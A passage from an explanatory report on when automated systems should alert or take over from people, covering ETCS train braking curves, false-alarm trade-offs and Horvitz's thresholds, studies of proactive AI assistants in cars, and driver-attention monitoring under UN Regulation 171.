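The distances are long partly because the computer uses worst-case assumptions. It allows for the train going faster than the instruments show, by 2.58% in the high-speed example, and for an accelerating train continuing to accelerate while the emergency brake builds up force. The train's position is also uncertain. The handbook for ERA's braking curve calculator (ERA, 2024) gives a standard error of 5 m plus 5% of the distance since the last reference point on the track, or 55 m after a kilometre.

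The largest allowance is often for the brakes. ETCS multiplies their nominal strength by one factor for variation on dry rails and another for wet rails. For the high-speed train, the dry factor is about 0.8, low enough that only one emergency stop in a billion would fall short of it. The wet factor is 0.893. The computer therefore calculates with only about 70% of the nominal braking strength, which makes the calculated braking distance on level track about 1.4 times as long.

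This reduces railway capacity, because a following train has to be far enough behind that its driver doesn't get an indication to brake. ERA calls the distance from the indication to the stopping point a major contributor to the gap between trains. At 300 km/h, a train takes 90 seconds to cover the 7,513 m in the example. Limited brake data can lengthen the distance. The two 160 km/h passenger examples in the table describe the same three-coach train, but the total is 357 m longer when the computer has only one overall figure for the brakes instead of detailed data.

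Drivers may then add their own margin. In the Delft master's thesis *Defining and Evaluating the Comfort Braking Curve in European Train Control System*, Saoulidis (2025) found that Dutch drivers stay below the speed curve on the display to be ready for the unexpected, and often coast before braking. The permitted speed lies close to the zone where the alarms start, so a driver who follows it exactly has little room for error. Saoulidis designed an earlier, gentler curve with constant deceleration. In simulations of the Amsterdam–Utrecht line, it fitted the existing timetable and used less energy than drivers' present habits. If the result holds outside a simulation, an earlier guide speed could reduce capacity less than it seems to, because drivers already brake early.

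### Trains that are already braking

ETCS can also intervene when a driver is braking correctly. Engineers at AŽD, a Czech signalling company, found this when colleagues automating train driving asked whether a train braking steadily to a stop short of its target could still trigger an intervention. Marek, Myslivec and Drápal (2020) showed that it could, using the example of a 640 m freight train slowing from 90 km/h at a constant 0.3 m/s². The train needs 1,042 m to stop and will do so 20 m before the end of its permitted track, but the computer commands the emergency brake about 650 m before that end.

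This happens because ETCS calculates as if the train will hold its current speed until it meets the emergency braking curve, even when its own measurements show that the train is slowing down. At the point of intervention, the freight train is moving at about 19 m/s. The computer allows 15.5 seconds for the emergency brake to build up, so it sets aside about 300 m of track for travel at that speed.

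Marek and colleagues propose using the measured deceleration, or only the part of it that is reliable. The computer would project the train's current braking forward and check whether the projection crosses the emergency curve. If it doesn't, the system gives no indication and does not intervene. If the driver releases the brake, the limits return. For a train at 90 km/h that is slowing at 0.175 m/s², the first brake intervention would move 887 m closer to the target and the indication 991 m closer.

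At present, a driver who is braking well enough may still see the speed gauge turn from yellow to orange and then hear an overspeed warning. Marek, Myslivec and colleagues (2020), in *Update on the proposal for improvements of the ETCS braking curves*, also suggest one yellow indication to start braking, then a neutral grey display for as long as the braking is sufficient.

The proposal gives up some protection. Measured deceleration describes only what the brakes are doing now, and a train that loses grip a moment later will be closer to its target than the present rules would have allowed. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that overestimating a train's braking makes ETCS intervene too late, which reduces safety directly. They argue that underestimating it reduces safety indirectly, because operators work around a system that is too strict. AŽD's *ETCS Braking curves* gives examples, such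 as when a platform lies close to the end of the permitted track, or when a long freight train has to pull right up to clear the points behind it. Staff can then switch to a mode with less supervision, and the driver loses much of the protection for the last part of the approach. Which risk is greater depends on how often this happens, and the proposal gives no figures for that.

ETCS used to allow the same time for the brakes to build up whether the train had to stop or only slow down a little, though a small reduction in speed needs only part of the build-up. According to Marek (2024), in *ETCS Braking curves*, the EU's 2023 specification corrects this, after engineers checked the new formula against more than 4,000 measurements. The change for measured deceleration was still under discussion in September 2024, with a tentative date of 2027. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024), in *How can ETCS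 braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour*, sought further corrections, asking a conference workshop how to handle adhesion better and how to avoid assuming the worst gradient anywhere under the train.

### The expected cost of intervening at time t

Cars and trains face the same trade-off. Let t be the time at which the machine acts, with larger values closer to the accident. Then:

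expected cost(t) = N(t) × cost of a nuisance intervention + F(t) × cost of a failed rescue

N(t), the probability of a nuisance intervention at time t, falls as t grows, because people who were going to act do so and the machine no longer has a reason to step in. F(t), the probability that the person would not have coped and the machine's action at time t comes too late, rises as t grows. The best time to intervene is when waiting a moment longer would add as much to the F term as it takes off the N term.

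The table below uses invented figures to apply this to 10,000 approaches at 20 m/s, in 60 of which the driver never reacts. The last two columns show the resulting nuisance interventions.

| Braking starts before impact | Nuisance interventions | Failed rescues | Total cost if a failure counts as 20 | Total cost if a failure counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
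| 2.5 s | 600 | 2 | 640 | 800 |
| 2.0 s | 150 | 10 | 350 | 1,150 |
| 1.5 s | 30 | 60 | 1,230 | 6,030 |

Every rescue started at 1.5 seconds fails, because the machine needs 1.55 seconds even on a dry road. Of the times listed, the best is 2 seconds if a failure counts as 20 nuisance interventions and 2.5 seconds if it counts as 100. The physics is the same in both cases, so the half-second difference comes entirely from how much worse a failure is judged to be than a nuisance intervention.

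The formula also helps explain why automatic braking comes later in cars than in trains. Needless braking in a car can cause a crash from behind, and late braking still takes much of the energy out of an impact, both of which favour waiting. A train driver can't steer out of danger, so early braking doesn't interrupt an escape, and a needless stop mostly causes delay and wear. Passing the end of the permitted track can mean a collision with another train, so railways accept many early interventions to avoid one late one.

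The best time has to be calculated separately for each step, and it is earlier for an alert because a needless alert does so little harm. The steps also affect each other, because a good alert changes which drivers still haven't braked when the machine is due to intervene. If most distracted drivers respond at 63 m, those who still haven't braked at 31 m are mainly people who cannot respond, for whom the machine should brake immediately, and people who are about to steer, for whom it should wait. A designer who improves the alert therefore has to recalculate the braking point.

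## Deciding when an alert is worth giving

A false alert can do harm because it interrupts the person and makes the next alert easier to ignore. Designers therefore have to decide how likely a hazard must be before the machine gives an alert. When hazards are rare, most alerts can be false even if the machine is very accurate.

### Why rare hazards make most alerts false

A *hit* is an alert when there is a hazard, a *miss* is a hazard with no alert, and a *false alarm* is an alert when there is no hazard. Experimenters use "false alarm" more broadly than Robson and colleagues, who reserved it for faulty equipment.

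Suppose 1 in every 1,000 cases has a hazard, and a machine detects 99% of hazards but gives an alert in 5% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and gives 4,995 false alarms, so about 2% of its 5,094 alerts are true. A second machine detects 80% of hazards but gives an alert in 0.1% of safe cases. It catches 80 hazards and gives about 100 false alarms, so about 44% of its alerts are true.

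The second machine could be the first one with a stricter setting. Signal detection theory separates a detector's *sensitivity*, meaning how well it distinguishes hazards from safe cases, from its *threshold*, meaning how much evidence it requires before giving an alert. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first machine has a d′ of 2.33 + 1.64 = 3.97 and the second has 0.84 + 3.09 = 3.93, which is practically the same. Raising the threshold removed almost 4,900 false alarms but added 19 misses.

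The share of alerts that are true, their *precision*, also depends heavily on how common the hazard is.

| Hazard present in | Precision at the low threshold | Precision at the high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 cases | 69% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 7% |

This makes laboratory results hard to apply. To collect enough data in an hour or two, experimenters often present a hazard in a third or half of all cases. Alerts that look trustworthy under those conditions may almost always be false in actual use.

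### Horvitz's thresholds

False alarms are acceptable if they do little harm compared with the benefit of a true alert. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) turns this comparison into a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether to help, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

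Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user does or doesn't want help. If p is the probability that the user wants it, then:

expected value of acting = p × value of a wanted action + (1 − p) × value of an unwanted action

The expected value of doing nothing has the same form. The machine should act once p is high enough for acting to have the greater expected value. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

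p* = C ÷ (C + B)

C is how much worse an action is than doing nothing if the person doesn't need help, and B is how much better it is if the person does. Asking first usually has a smaller C than acting, but also a smaller B. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the person needs help falls in a middle range. Doing nothing is best below that range, and acting is best above it.

In an escalation sequence, an alert can take the place of the question. The following values are invented, with doing nothing set to zero.

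| Step | Value if the person doesn't need help | Value if the person does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alert | −1 | 50 | 51p − 1 |
| Machine takeover | −30 | 100 | 130p − 30 |

The alert is better than doing nothing when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The takeover is better than the alert when 130p − 30 is greater than 51p − 1, which means p is above 29/79, or about 37%. A designer who compared the takeover only with doing nothing would set the threshold at 30/130, or about 23%, and the machine would take control when p is between 23% and 37%, where an alert is better.

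With these values, the alerts of the first machine in the earlier example do slightly more harm than good. Its 99 hits gain 4,950 and its false alarms lose 4,995. The stricter machine gains 4,000 from its hits and loses only about 100. The best threshold for this detector lies between those of the two machines. If the detector's evidence follows normal curves, at that threshold it should detect about 89% of hazards and give false alarms in 0.3% of safe cases, for a net gain of about 4,100. Only 22% of its alerts would be true, so low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong.

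The values change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. A busy pilot is often both deep in a task and in a hurry, so it isn't obvious whether a higher workload should raise or lower the threshold.

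The rule also needs a realistic estimate of p. LookOut's developers first trained it on 500 messages that called for using the calendar and 500 that didn't. If only one message in twenty concerns a meeting, a probability learned from an even mix will be much too high unless it is corrected. LookOut kept learning from each user's own mail, which could correct the estimate over time. An assistant that watches for crashes can't learn the same way because it encounters too few of them.

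### How false alarms change behaviour

People's responses to an alert depend on the false alarms that came before it, but in the calculation above an alert is always worth 50 when the person needs help. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* defines *compliance* as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and *reliance* as the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. The distinction appeared in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), which reported an experiment whose results suggested that trust in a warning system has these two dimensions. Joachim Meyer then used it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* to analyse how people ought to respond to warnings.

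In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. If a collision warning often sounds for no reason, a driver has reason to doubt the system when it sounds but not when it stays silent. In the first example above, the machine is wrong in only about one in 95,000 cases when it stays silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid. The others heard a voice alarm that was either perfect or made one kind of error, and the researchers told them which kind to expect.

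| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Time to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect alarm. False alarms made responses four times slower, and slower than the 0.91 seconds taken by students with no alarm. The students who got false alarms still answered 93% of the true alarms, so they seem to have checked the gauge before believing the voice. However, they wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alarms.

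False alarms also reduced reliance, even though the false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure and its users could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent. Their tracking error in the quiet period before any alarm was 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing false alarms from missed failures.

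Another experiment supported the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. In 80 encounters, the basic on-off alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses for the first 12 pilots, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses for another 12. The second group responded about a second later in some conditions, which would be expected if compliance had fallen. But they tracked better and identified conflicts much more accurately, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89.

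Part of that gain may have come from the delay, since a conflict is easier to judge as the aircraft get closer, but Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the gain. The two experiments also differed in how often alerts were false. About 72% of alerts were true in the false-alarm-prone version of the traffic display, compared with 56% in the gauge experiment. A modest number of false alarms may be acceptable if it means fewer misses, but a large number makes people slow and suspicious. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where most alerts are false, which is common when hazards are rare.

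The thresholds also change when people start ignoring alerts. Suppose false alarms have taught people to ignore half of all alerts, as prescribers ignore many drug warnings, so that a needed alert is worth 25 instead of 50. The alert threshold then rises from 2% to almost 4%, and the threshold for machine takeover falls from 37% to 28%. Giving too many alerts therefore narrows the range in which an alert is the best step and strengthens the case for machine takeover.

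### Graded warnings

Designers can use several thresholds instead of choosing one. A *graded* warning gets stronger as the danger or the machine's confidence increases, while a *single-stage* warning is either on or off. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested an early graded warning, the likelihood alarm, which indicated the probability that something was wrong. Participants did a tracking task and also judged whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal". A simulated monitor gave its estimate in colour or synthetic speech.

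Sorkin and colleagues concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to mental load. The evidence for this is thin. Only four people took part, and according to Wickens and Colcombe, the alarm didn't improve tracking and helped with monitoring only when tracking was difficult.

Lee, Hoffman and Hayes ran a larger test in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (2004). Forty people followed another car in a driving simulator while using a spoken email system. Over three 15-minute drives, the car ahead braked 21 times, with varying severity. Half the drivers had a graded warning that responded to all 21, and half had a single-stage warning that responded only to the three severe ones. Every warning included a visual icon, paired with a sound for some drivers in each half and a vibrating seat for the others. Only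 the last severe event put the driver on course for a collision.

Three of the 20 drivers with graded warnings crashed, compared with seven of the 20 with single-stage warnings, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.144). Lee and colleagues therefore also used a finer measure of the safety margin, based on how close in time each driver came to a collision. Averaged over all events, it was 5.18 seconds with graded warnings and 5.15 with single-stage ones, a statistically significant difference but too small to matter much on a road. The meaningful advantage was in the severe event that required braking, where the graded warning had alerted drivers earlier.

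The extra warnings did not increase unnecessary braking. In events that required no response, drivers with graded warnings braked about 3% of the time and those with single-stage warnings 5%. But drivers with graded warnings took their foot off the accelerator in 89% of these events, compared with 54% for those with single-stage warnings. Lee and colleagues count this as an appropriate response, because it prepares the driver in case the car ahead brakes harder. However, it also briefly interrupts driving in most harmless events, and the drivers in the study, who had the system for about an hour, may tolerate that better than drivers who have it for years.

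In a second experiment, 20 drivers tried all four versions and ranked them from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. Lee and colleagues report that drivers trusted graded warnings more, but trust differed more between seat vibration and sound than between graded and single-stage warnings. Graded vibration averaged 3.06 for trust and single-stage vibration 2.75, while the two sounds averaged 2.13 and 2.06. Drivers also found the sounds more annoying. The type of signal made no measurable difference to how well people drove, so a designer can choose the less annoying one.

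Wickens and Colcombe had pilots use both an on-off alert and a three-level alert, whose middle level meant that a conflict was possible. The pilots did not benefit from the added level. In the first experiment, their tracking was slightly worse with three levels. In both experiments, they responded more slowly to some of the three-level alerts when tracking was difficult.

The two studies may differ because drivers can act on a mild warning more easily than pilots can. A driver can lift a foot off the accelerator, which takes almost no effort and helps if the danger is real. A pilot who hears that there may be a conflict has to look at the display and work out whether there is one, which takes nearly as much effort as responding to a full alert. The early ground-collision caution had the same problem, since it sent pilots looking for a cause. More levels could make matters worse if people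 reduce them to two, ignoring the lower levels and treating the upper ones as alarms.

Each level also needs its own threshold. Suppose a designer uses both thresholds from the first example, giving a full alert above the higher one and a mild alert between the two. The mild alert would catch the 19 hazards that the full alert misses, but it would also produce about 4,900 false alarms, so only 0.4% of mild alerts would be true. If people responded to it as well as to a full alert, it would be worth giving only if a needless mild alert did less than a fifth as much harm as a needless full one. A small change of colour on a display might meet that condition, but a spoken message probably wouldn't.

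### When an assistant should speak unprompted

AI assistants that start conversations on their own face the same decision. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied such assistants for programmers. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated fully automated car. The passengers had no driving to do, so the voice assistant only explained the ride, but it still had to decide whether each event was worth an interruption.

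Every passenger experienced two policies. Under the first, the assistant spoke at once about every event. Under the second, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers either watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone without breaks. After each event, they rated the assistant from 1 to 7. In each pair of ratings below, the first number is for speaking at every event and the second is for the selective policy.

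| Event and passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle, phone task | Speaks at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, phone task | Waits | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point, video | Waits | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown, video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |
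| Pedestrian crossing, watching road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone, watching road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |

Waiting worked best because it made messages less interrupting and more appropriate, with no significant loss of usefulness. The low interruption scores for silence are less informative, since an assistant that says nothing can hardly interrupt. Silence made the assistant less useful in all three cases, and passengers found silence clearly more appropriate only for the mild slowdown.

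In the emergency vehicle row, the message and its timing were identical under both policies, but passengers found it about half a point more interrupting under the selective one, perhaps because it stood out more. This gives an idea of how far ratings can shift for reasons other than the message or its timing. The improvements from waiting were about three times as large as this shift.

LookOut had used a similar delay. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that this time increased with message length, up to a limit. LookOut then waited about that long before making its offer. An assistant system can delay news that stays useful, such as a later arrival time, but a collision warning loses its value within seconds, so the system can postpone it only as far as the timing calculation allows.

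Hamid and colleagues chose the response to each event in advance, so their experiment tests whether people like a selective policy, not whether a machine can work one out during a ride. The participants were 19 to 30 years old, and most had never used an automated vehicle. Trust in the assistant's decisions averaged about 5 out of 7 under both policies, but participants differed widely. People who already trusted automated vehicles tended to rate the selective policy more favourably, while those who did not trust them preferred to hear more.

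Some passengers disliked the silence because they couldn't tell whether the car had noticed the pedestrian. One said that it "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". This makes it hard to know how far to rely on the system, because silence can mean either that it judged the event unimportant or that it missed it. Several passengers suggested a brief acknowledgement, with the details later or not at all. In Horvitz's formula, that lowers C, the penalty for speaking needlessly, so the assistant could justify an acknowledgement at a lower probability than a full message. It would still have to leave out some events, or people would learn to ignore the acknowledgements.

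## Checking whether the human is attending

Brand and Schulte's three questions leave out whether the pilot responds to an alert. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision to check that the driver is attending. Its escalation sequence starts when the driver's attention lapses, whether or not there is a hazard on the road.

The vehicle rules of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) apply in the EU and Japan but not in the United States. Its Regulation 171 covers systems that control steering and speed continuously. The machine does most of the handling while the driver watches, so the out-of-the-loop problem lasts the whole journey. UNECE expects that the better such a system works, the less its driver will supervise it. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) cites research in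 which drivers accustomed to assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually. Mütze is the automation expert at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety.

### What a car can measure

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | The driver can steer at once | Eyes and mind may be elsewhere |
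| Head posture | Where the face is pointing | Eyes can move without the head |
| Gaze | Where the eyes are pointing | The driver may not take in what is there |
| Steering and pedal use | The driver is acting on the road | When the machine steers well, an attentive driver does as little as a sleeping one |
| Physiology, such as heart rate | Strain or drowsiness | What the person is attending to |

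Regulation 171 relies mainly on the driver's hands, gaze and head posture. The car must monitor hands and gaze. It may use head posture when it cannot determine gaze, or when head posture reveals a lapse in attention sooner. Hands are the easiest signal to fake. According to Mütze, some cars register a weight on the steering wheel as a hand.

Gaze is harder to fake, but a driver can stare at the brake lights ahead while thinking about a phone call, and the camera will register full attention. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Yet the regulation defines disengagement as an inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Most of that is mental, so the car has to infer it from the two physical signs it measures.

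The carmaker decides which areas are relevant to driving, and when. The dashboard does not count as relevant. ETSC proposed this rule because drivers often mount phones there and because touchscreens mix driving information with music and apps. The EU's separate rules for distraction warnings are weaker on this point, because they require a car to detect only long looks towards the lap or feet. Mütze therefore considers a system that meets only this minimum virtually useless.

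A driver who falls asleep sitting upright with a hand on the wheel is a difficult case for the regulation, which treats drivers as visually disengaged when their gaze or head points away from the relevant areas. Read literally, this may not include a driver whose eyes are closed but whose head faces forward. Carmakers must also have a strategy for long periods without driver input, such as a drowsiness check, but the regulation sets no time limit for it.

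*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the federal road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The figure of 43 leaves out the drivers whom the monitoring woke, so it is not a failure rate.

### The four steps of Regulation 171

The regulation names four steps, and each of the first three ends when the driver does what the car has requested.

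1. *Hands-on request.* A symbol on the display tells the driver to hold the wheel. Taking hold of it ends the request.
2. *Eyes-on request.* A visual signal comes with a sound or vibration, unless the car can be sure that the driver has seen it. Looking back at a relevant area ends the request.
3. *Direct control alert.* The car instructs the driver to steer without assistance immediately, and in some cases to control the speed as well. Only doing so ends the alert.
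4. *Driver unavailability response.* The car brings itself to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car whose system can propose lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane if that is safe.

The first three steps are alerts and the fourth is a machine takeover. The regulation sets the latest time for each, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. The table shows the slowest permitted sequence, with the distance the car covers at 130 km/h.

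| Step | Driver looks away | Driver lets go of the wheel | Driver lets go but watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s, 180 m | 5 s, 180 m | 10 s, 360 m |
| Stronger request | 8 s, 290 m | 15 s, 540 m | 20 s, 720 m |
| Direct control alert | 13 s, 470 m | No set time | No set time |
| Machine takeover begins | 18 s, 650 m | 25 s, 900 m | 30 s, 1,080 m |

The stronger hands-on request must add a sound or vibration to the symbol. The takeover must begin within 10 seconds of the first stronger request, which gives the 18, 25 and 30 seconds in the last row. If the driver looks away and lets go, the faster sequence in the first column applies. Below 10 km/h, the car doesn't have to make these requests.

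Over those 650 m, the car continues to steer and keep its distance, and it must also have automatic emergency braking. The danger is that the machine misses a hazard while the driver isn't looking. If the car starts slowing after 650 m at 2 m/s², a rate assumed here for illustration, it needs another 18 seconds and about 330 m to stop.

These are upper limits, and a carmaker can design the system to act much sooner. The system may start at any step, skip steps or give several warnings at once. If a driver slumps over the wheel, for example, it could go straight to the direct control alert. It may also delay a warning while another is active.

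The older rules, in UN Regulation 79, were far slower. As Mütze describes them, the car checked only for hands on the wheel. It gave a visual warning after 15 seconds and a sound after 30, and the system switched itself off after a minute, in which a car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres. Switching off was also the wrong response to a driver who had lost consciousness, because it left nobody steering.

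A driver who repeatedly looks away can still stay within the new limits. A look back at the road counts as renewed attention if it lasts long enough for the situation, and at least 200 milliseconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 seconds would have their eyes off the road 96% of the time without reaching the five-second limit. UNECE therefore requires carmakers to deal with repeated short looks away, for instance by making the request immediately or demanding a longer look back, but lets them choose how.

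The car must also be able to lock drivers out of the assistance if they keep ignoring the requests, at the latest once it has begun more than one takeover. The lockout lasts until the next time they start the car. A driver who always reacts to the stronger request, after nearly eight seconds, never triggers a takeover, so they are locked out only if the carmaker has chosen a stricter rule than the minimum.

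### Whether five seconds is too long

Shortly before countries voted on the regulation in January 2024, Mütze argued that the first eyes-on request, after five seconds, would come too late. A 2006 study of everyday driving found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's distraction warnings allow 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, plus 1.5 seconds in exceptional circumstances. The five-second limit applies the extra 1.5 seconds at all times, though the negotiators presented it as a simplification of that rule. ETSC wanted two seconds, or failing that 3.5, but the adopted text kept five.

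The two-second finding is a good reason for an earlier request, but it does not settle where the limit should be. The study is from 2006, before modern assisted driving, and the risk may differ when the machine steers. A car that holds its lane is less likely to drift during a two-second glance, but a driver who has stopped supervising may need longer to understand what is happening. A two-second limit would also produce many more needless requests, because drivers look away for two seconds far more often than for five, usually without harm.

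The regulation permits a compromise because a carmaker can act before the limit. For example, the car could vibrate mildly after two seconds and make a sound after five. A driver looking at a phone may miss a symbol on the dashboard, which is presumably why the eyes-on request normally needs a sound or vibration as well.

Even a two-second limit would not protect a driver from every hazard. At 72 km/h, a car covers 100 m in five seconds and 40 m in two. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 63 m to stop, so an obstacle that appears just after the driver looks away can become unavoidable before the first request or soon after it. Automatic braking has to handle that obstacle, since the attention sequence only limits how long the driver remains unable to help.

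### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself

The original text of Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It lets the car change lanes only if the driver commands the manoeuvre or confirms a proposal. If the driver doesn't answer the proposal, the car stays in its lane, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A system-initiated manoeuvre is closer to level 6, because the car gives notice, at least three seconds ahead where possible, and proceeds unless the driver intervenes. The attention check matters more for these manoeuvres because an inattentive driver's silence counts as consent, so the car may not begin any manoeuvre while it detects disengagement or is giving a disengagement warning.

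Two later versions, which UNECE calls series of amendments, relax these restrictions.

| Version | Status in early December 2026 | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | In force since September 2024 | Hands-on driving, with manoeuvres the driver commands or confirms |
| 01 series | Binding since 26 September 2025 | On motorways, hands-free lane keeping and lane changes, and hands-on lane changes that the car initiates |
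| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026 | System-initiated manoeuvres on other roads, and during hands-free driving |

The 2025 date comes from a notice by the United Nations (2025), and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the proposal. A briefing by Japan's transport ministry, MLIT's *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025), shows the restriction to motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists the adoption of the 02 series. The 01 series became binding six months after the UN notified the member countries, so on the same timetable the 02 series would become binding in about January 2027.

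Negotiators also want to extend hands-free driving to roads that resemble motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a May 2026 draft that defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no level crossings or junctions. The car would have to verify these features for at least 500 m or 30 seconds before it could stop requesting hands on the wheel. It would have to resume these requests at least seven seconds before such a road ends, or about 250 m at 130 km/h. If the original ten-second interval before the stronger request also applied here, a driver who missed a first request made seven seconds ahead would pass the end of the road before the second.

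The draft sets a two-second limit on disengagement for starting a manoeuvre, so ETSC's preferred figure would apply when the car is about to change lanes. The first eyes-on request can still come after five seconds. The draft also appears to count the dashboard as a relevant place to look for up to three seconds, which would weaken the rule ETSC had secured. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the expert group sent the draft to a vote scheduled for November 2026. China objected that the new road category does not fit its own classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

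There is little evidence for these extensions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that in January 2026 China asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough before they were extended, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting task force replied that each new version adds uses and is not meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the parent group said that safety data from any country would be welcome. Neither chair cited results from road use. Norway also argued that combining hands-free driving with system-initiated manoeuvres may bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, in which the driver is allowed to disengage.

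Some hands-free systems are already approved in Europe, including Ford's BlueCruise and a BMW system that offers automated lane changes on motorways (RDW, *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*). RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has also approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which performs more of the driving than most systems. After testing it for more than 18 months, RDW argues in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance.

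This claim comes from the body that granted the approval, and it compares Tesla's system only with other assisted driving, not with an attentive driver who has no assistance. Mütze considers it unclear whether continuous assistance improves safety at all. The claim is also hard for outsiders to check because, according to Popa, Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed. But RDW stresses that the American and European versions are not comparable, so reports of sleeping drivers in America don't show that the monitoring fails in Europe.

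The approval could soon apply across the EU. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says member states may vote on 15 December 2026, and Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one national approval.

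Letting drivers take their hands off the wheel removes one kind of false escalation. Under the original text, a driver who was watching the road with both hands in their lap could face a machine takeover after 30 seconds. But without hands on the wheel, the car can judge attention only from the driver's eyes and head, and a driver whose hands are in their lap needs longer to take the wheel.

### Whether the person has looked at what changed

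The assistant can check whether the person has looked at the particular thing that changed, which is a stricter test than whether their eyes are on the road. Suppose a pilot's display shows a new altitude limit. The assistant can record when the limit changed and when the pilot last looked at that part of the display. If the pilot hasn't looked there since the change, they probably don't know the new limit, and the assistant should give an alert. Otherwise, it can stay silent. This should produce fewer nuisance alerts than announcing every change.

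Even in a cockpit, a pilot can look at a number without taking it in, or can have good reason to leave it for later. Schwerd and Schulte's gaze-triggered alerts had this problem, and their trial was too small to establish whether such alerts help people notice more changes.

The test has a further weakness on the road. A cockpit computer has a record of when it changed its own display, but a car can check only whether the driver has looked at objects its cameras have detected. The driver most needs to see the cyclists that the cameras miss, and the car cannot check whether the driver has looked at those.

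### Two ways of being wrong

A monitoring system can escalate against someone who is attending, or wait on someone who only appears to be.

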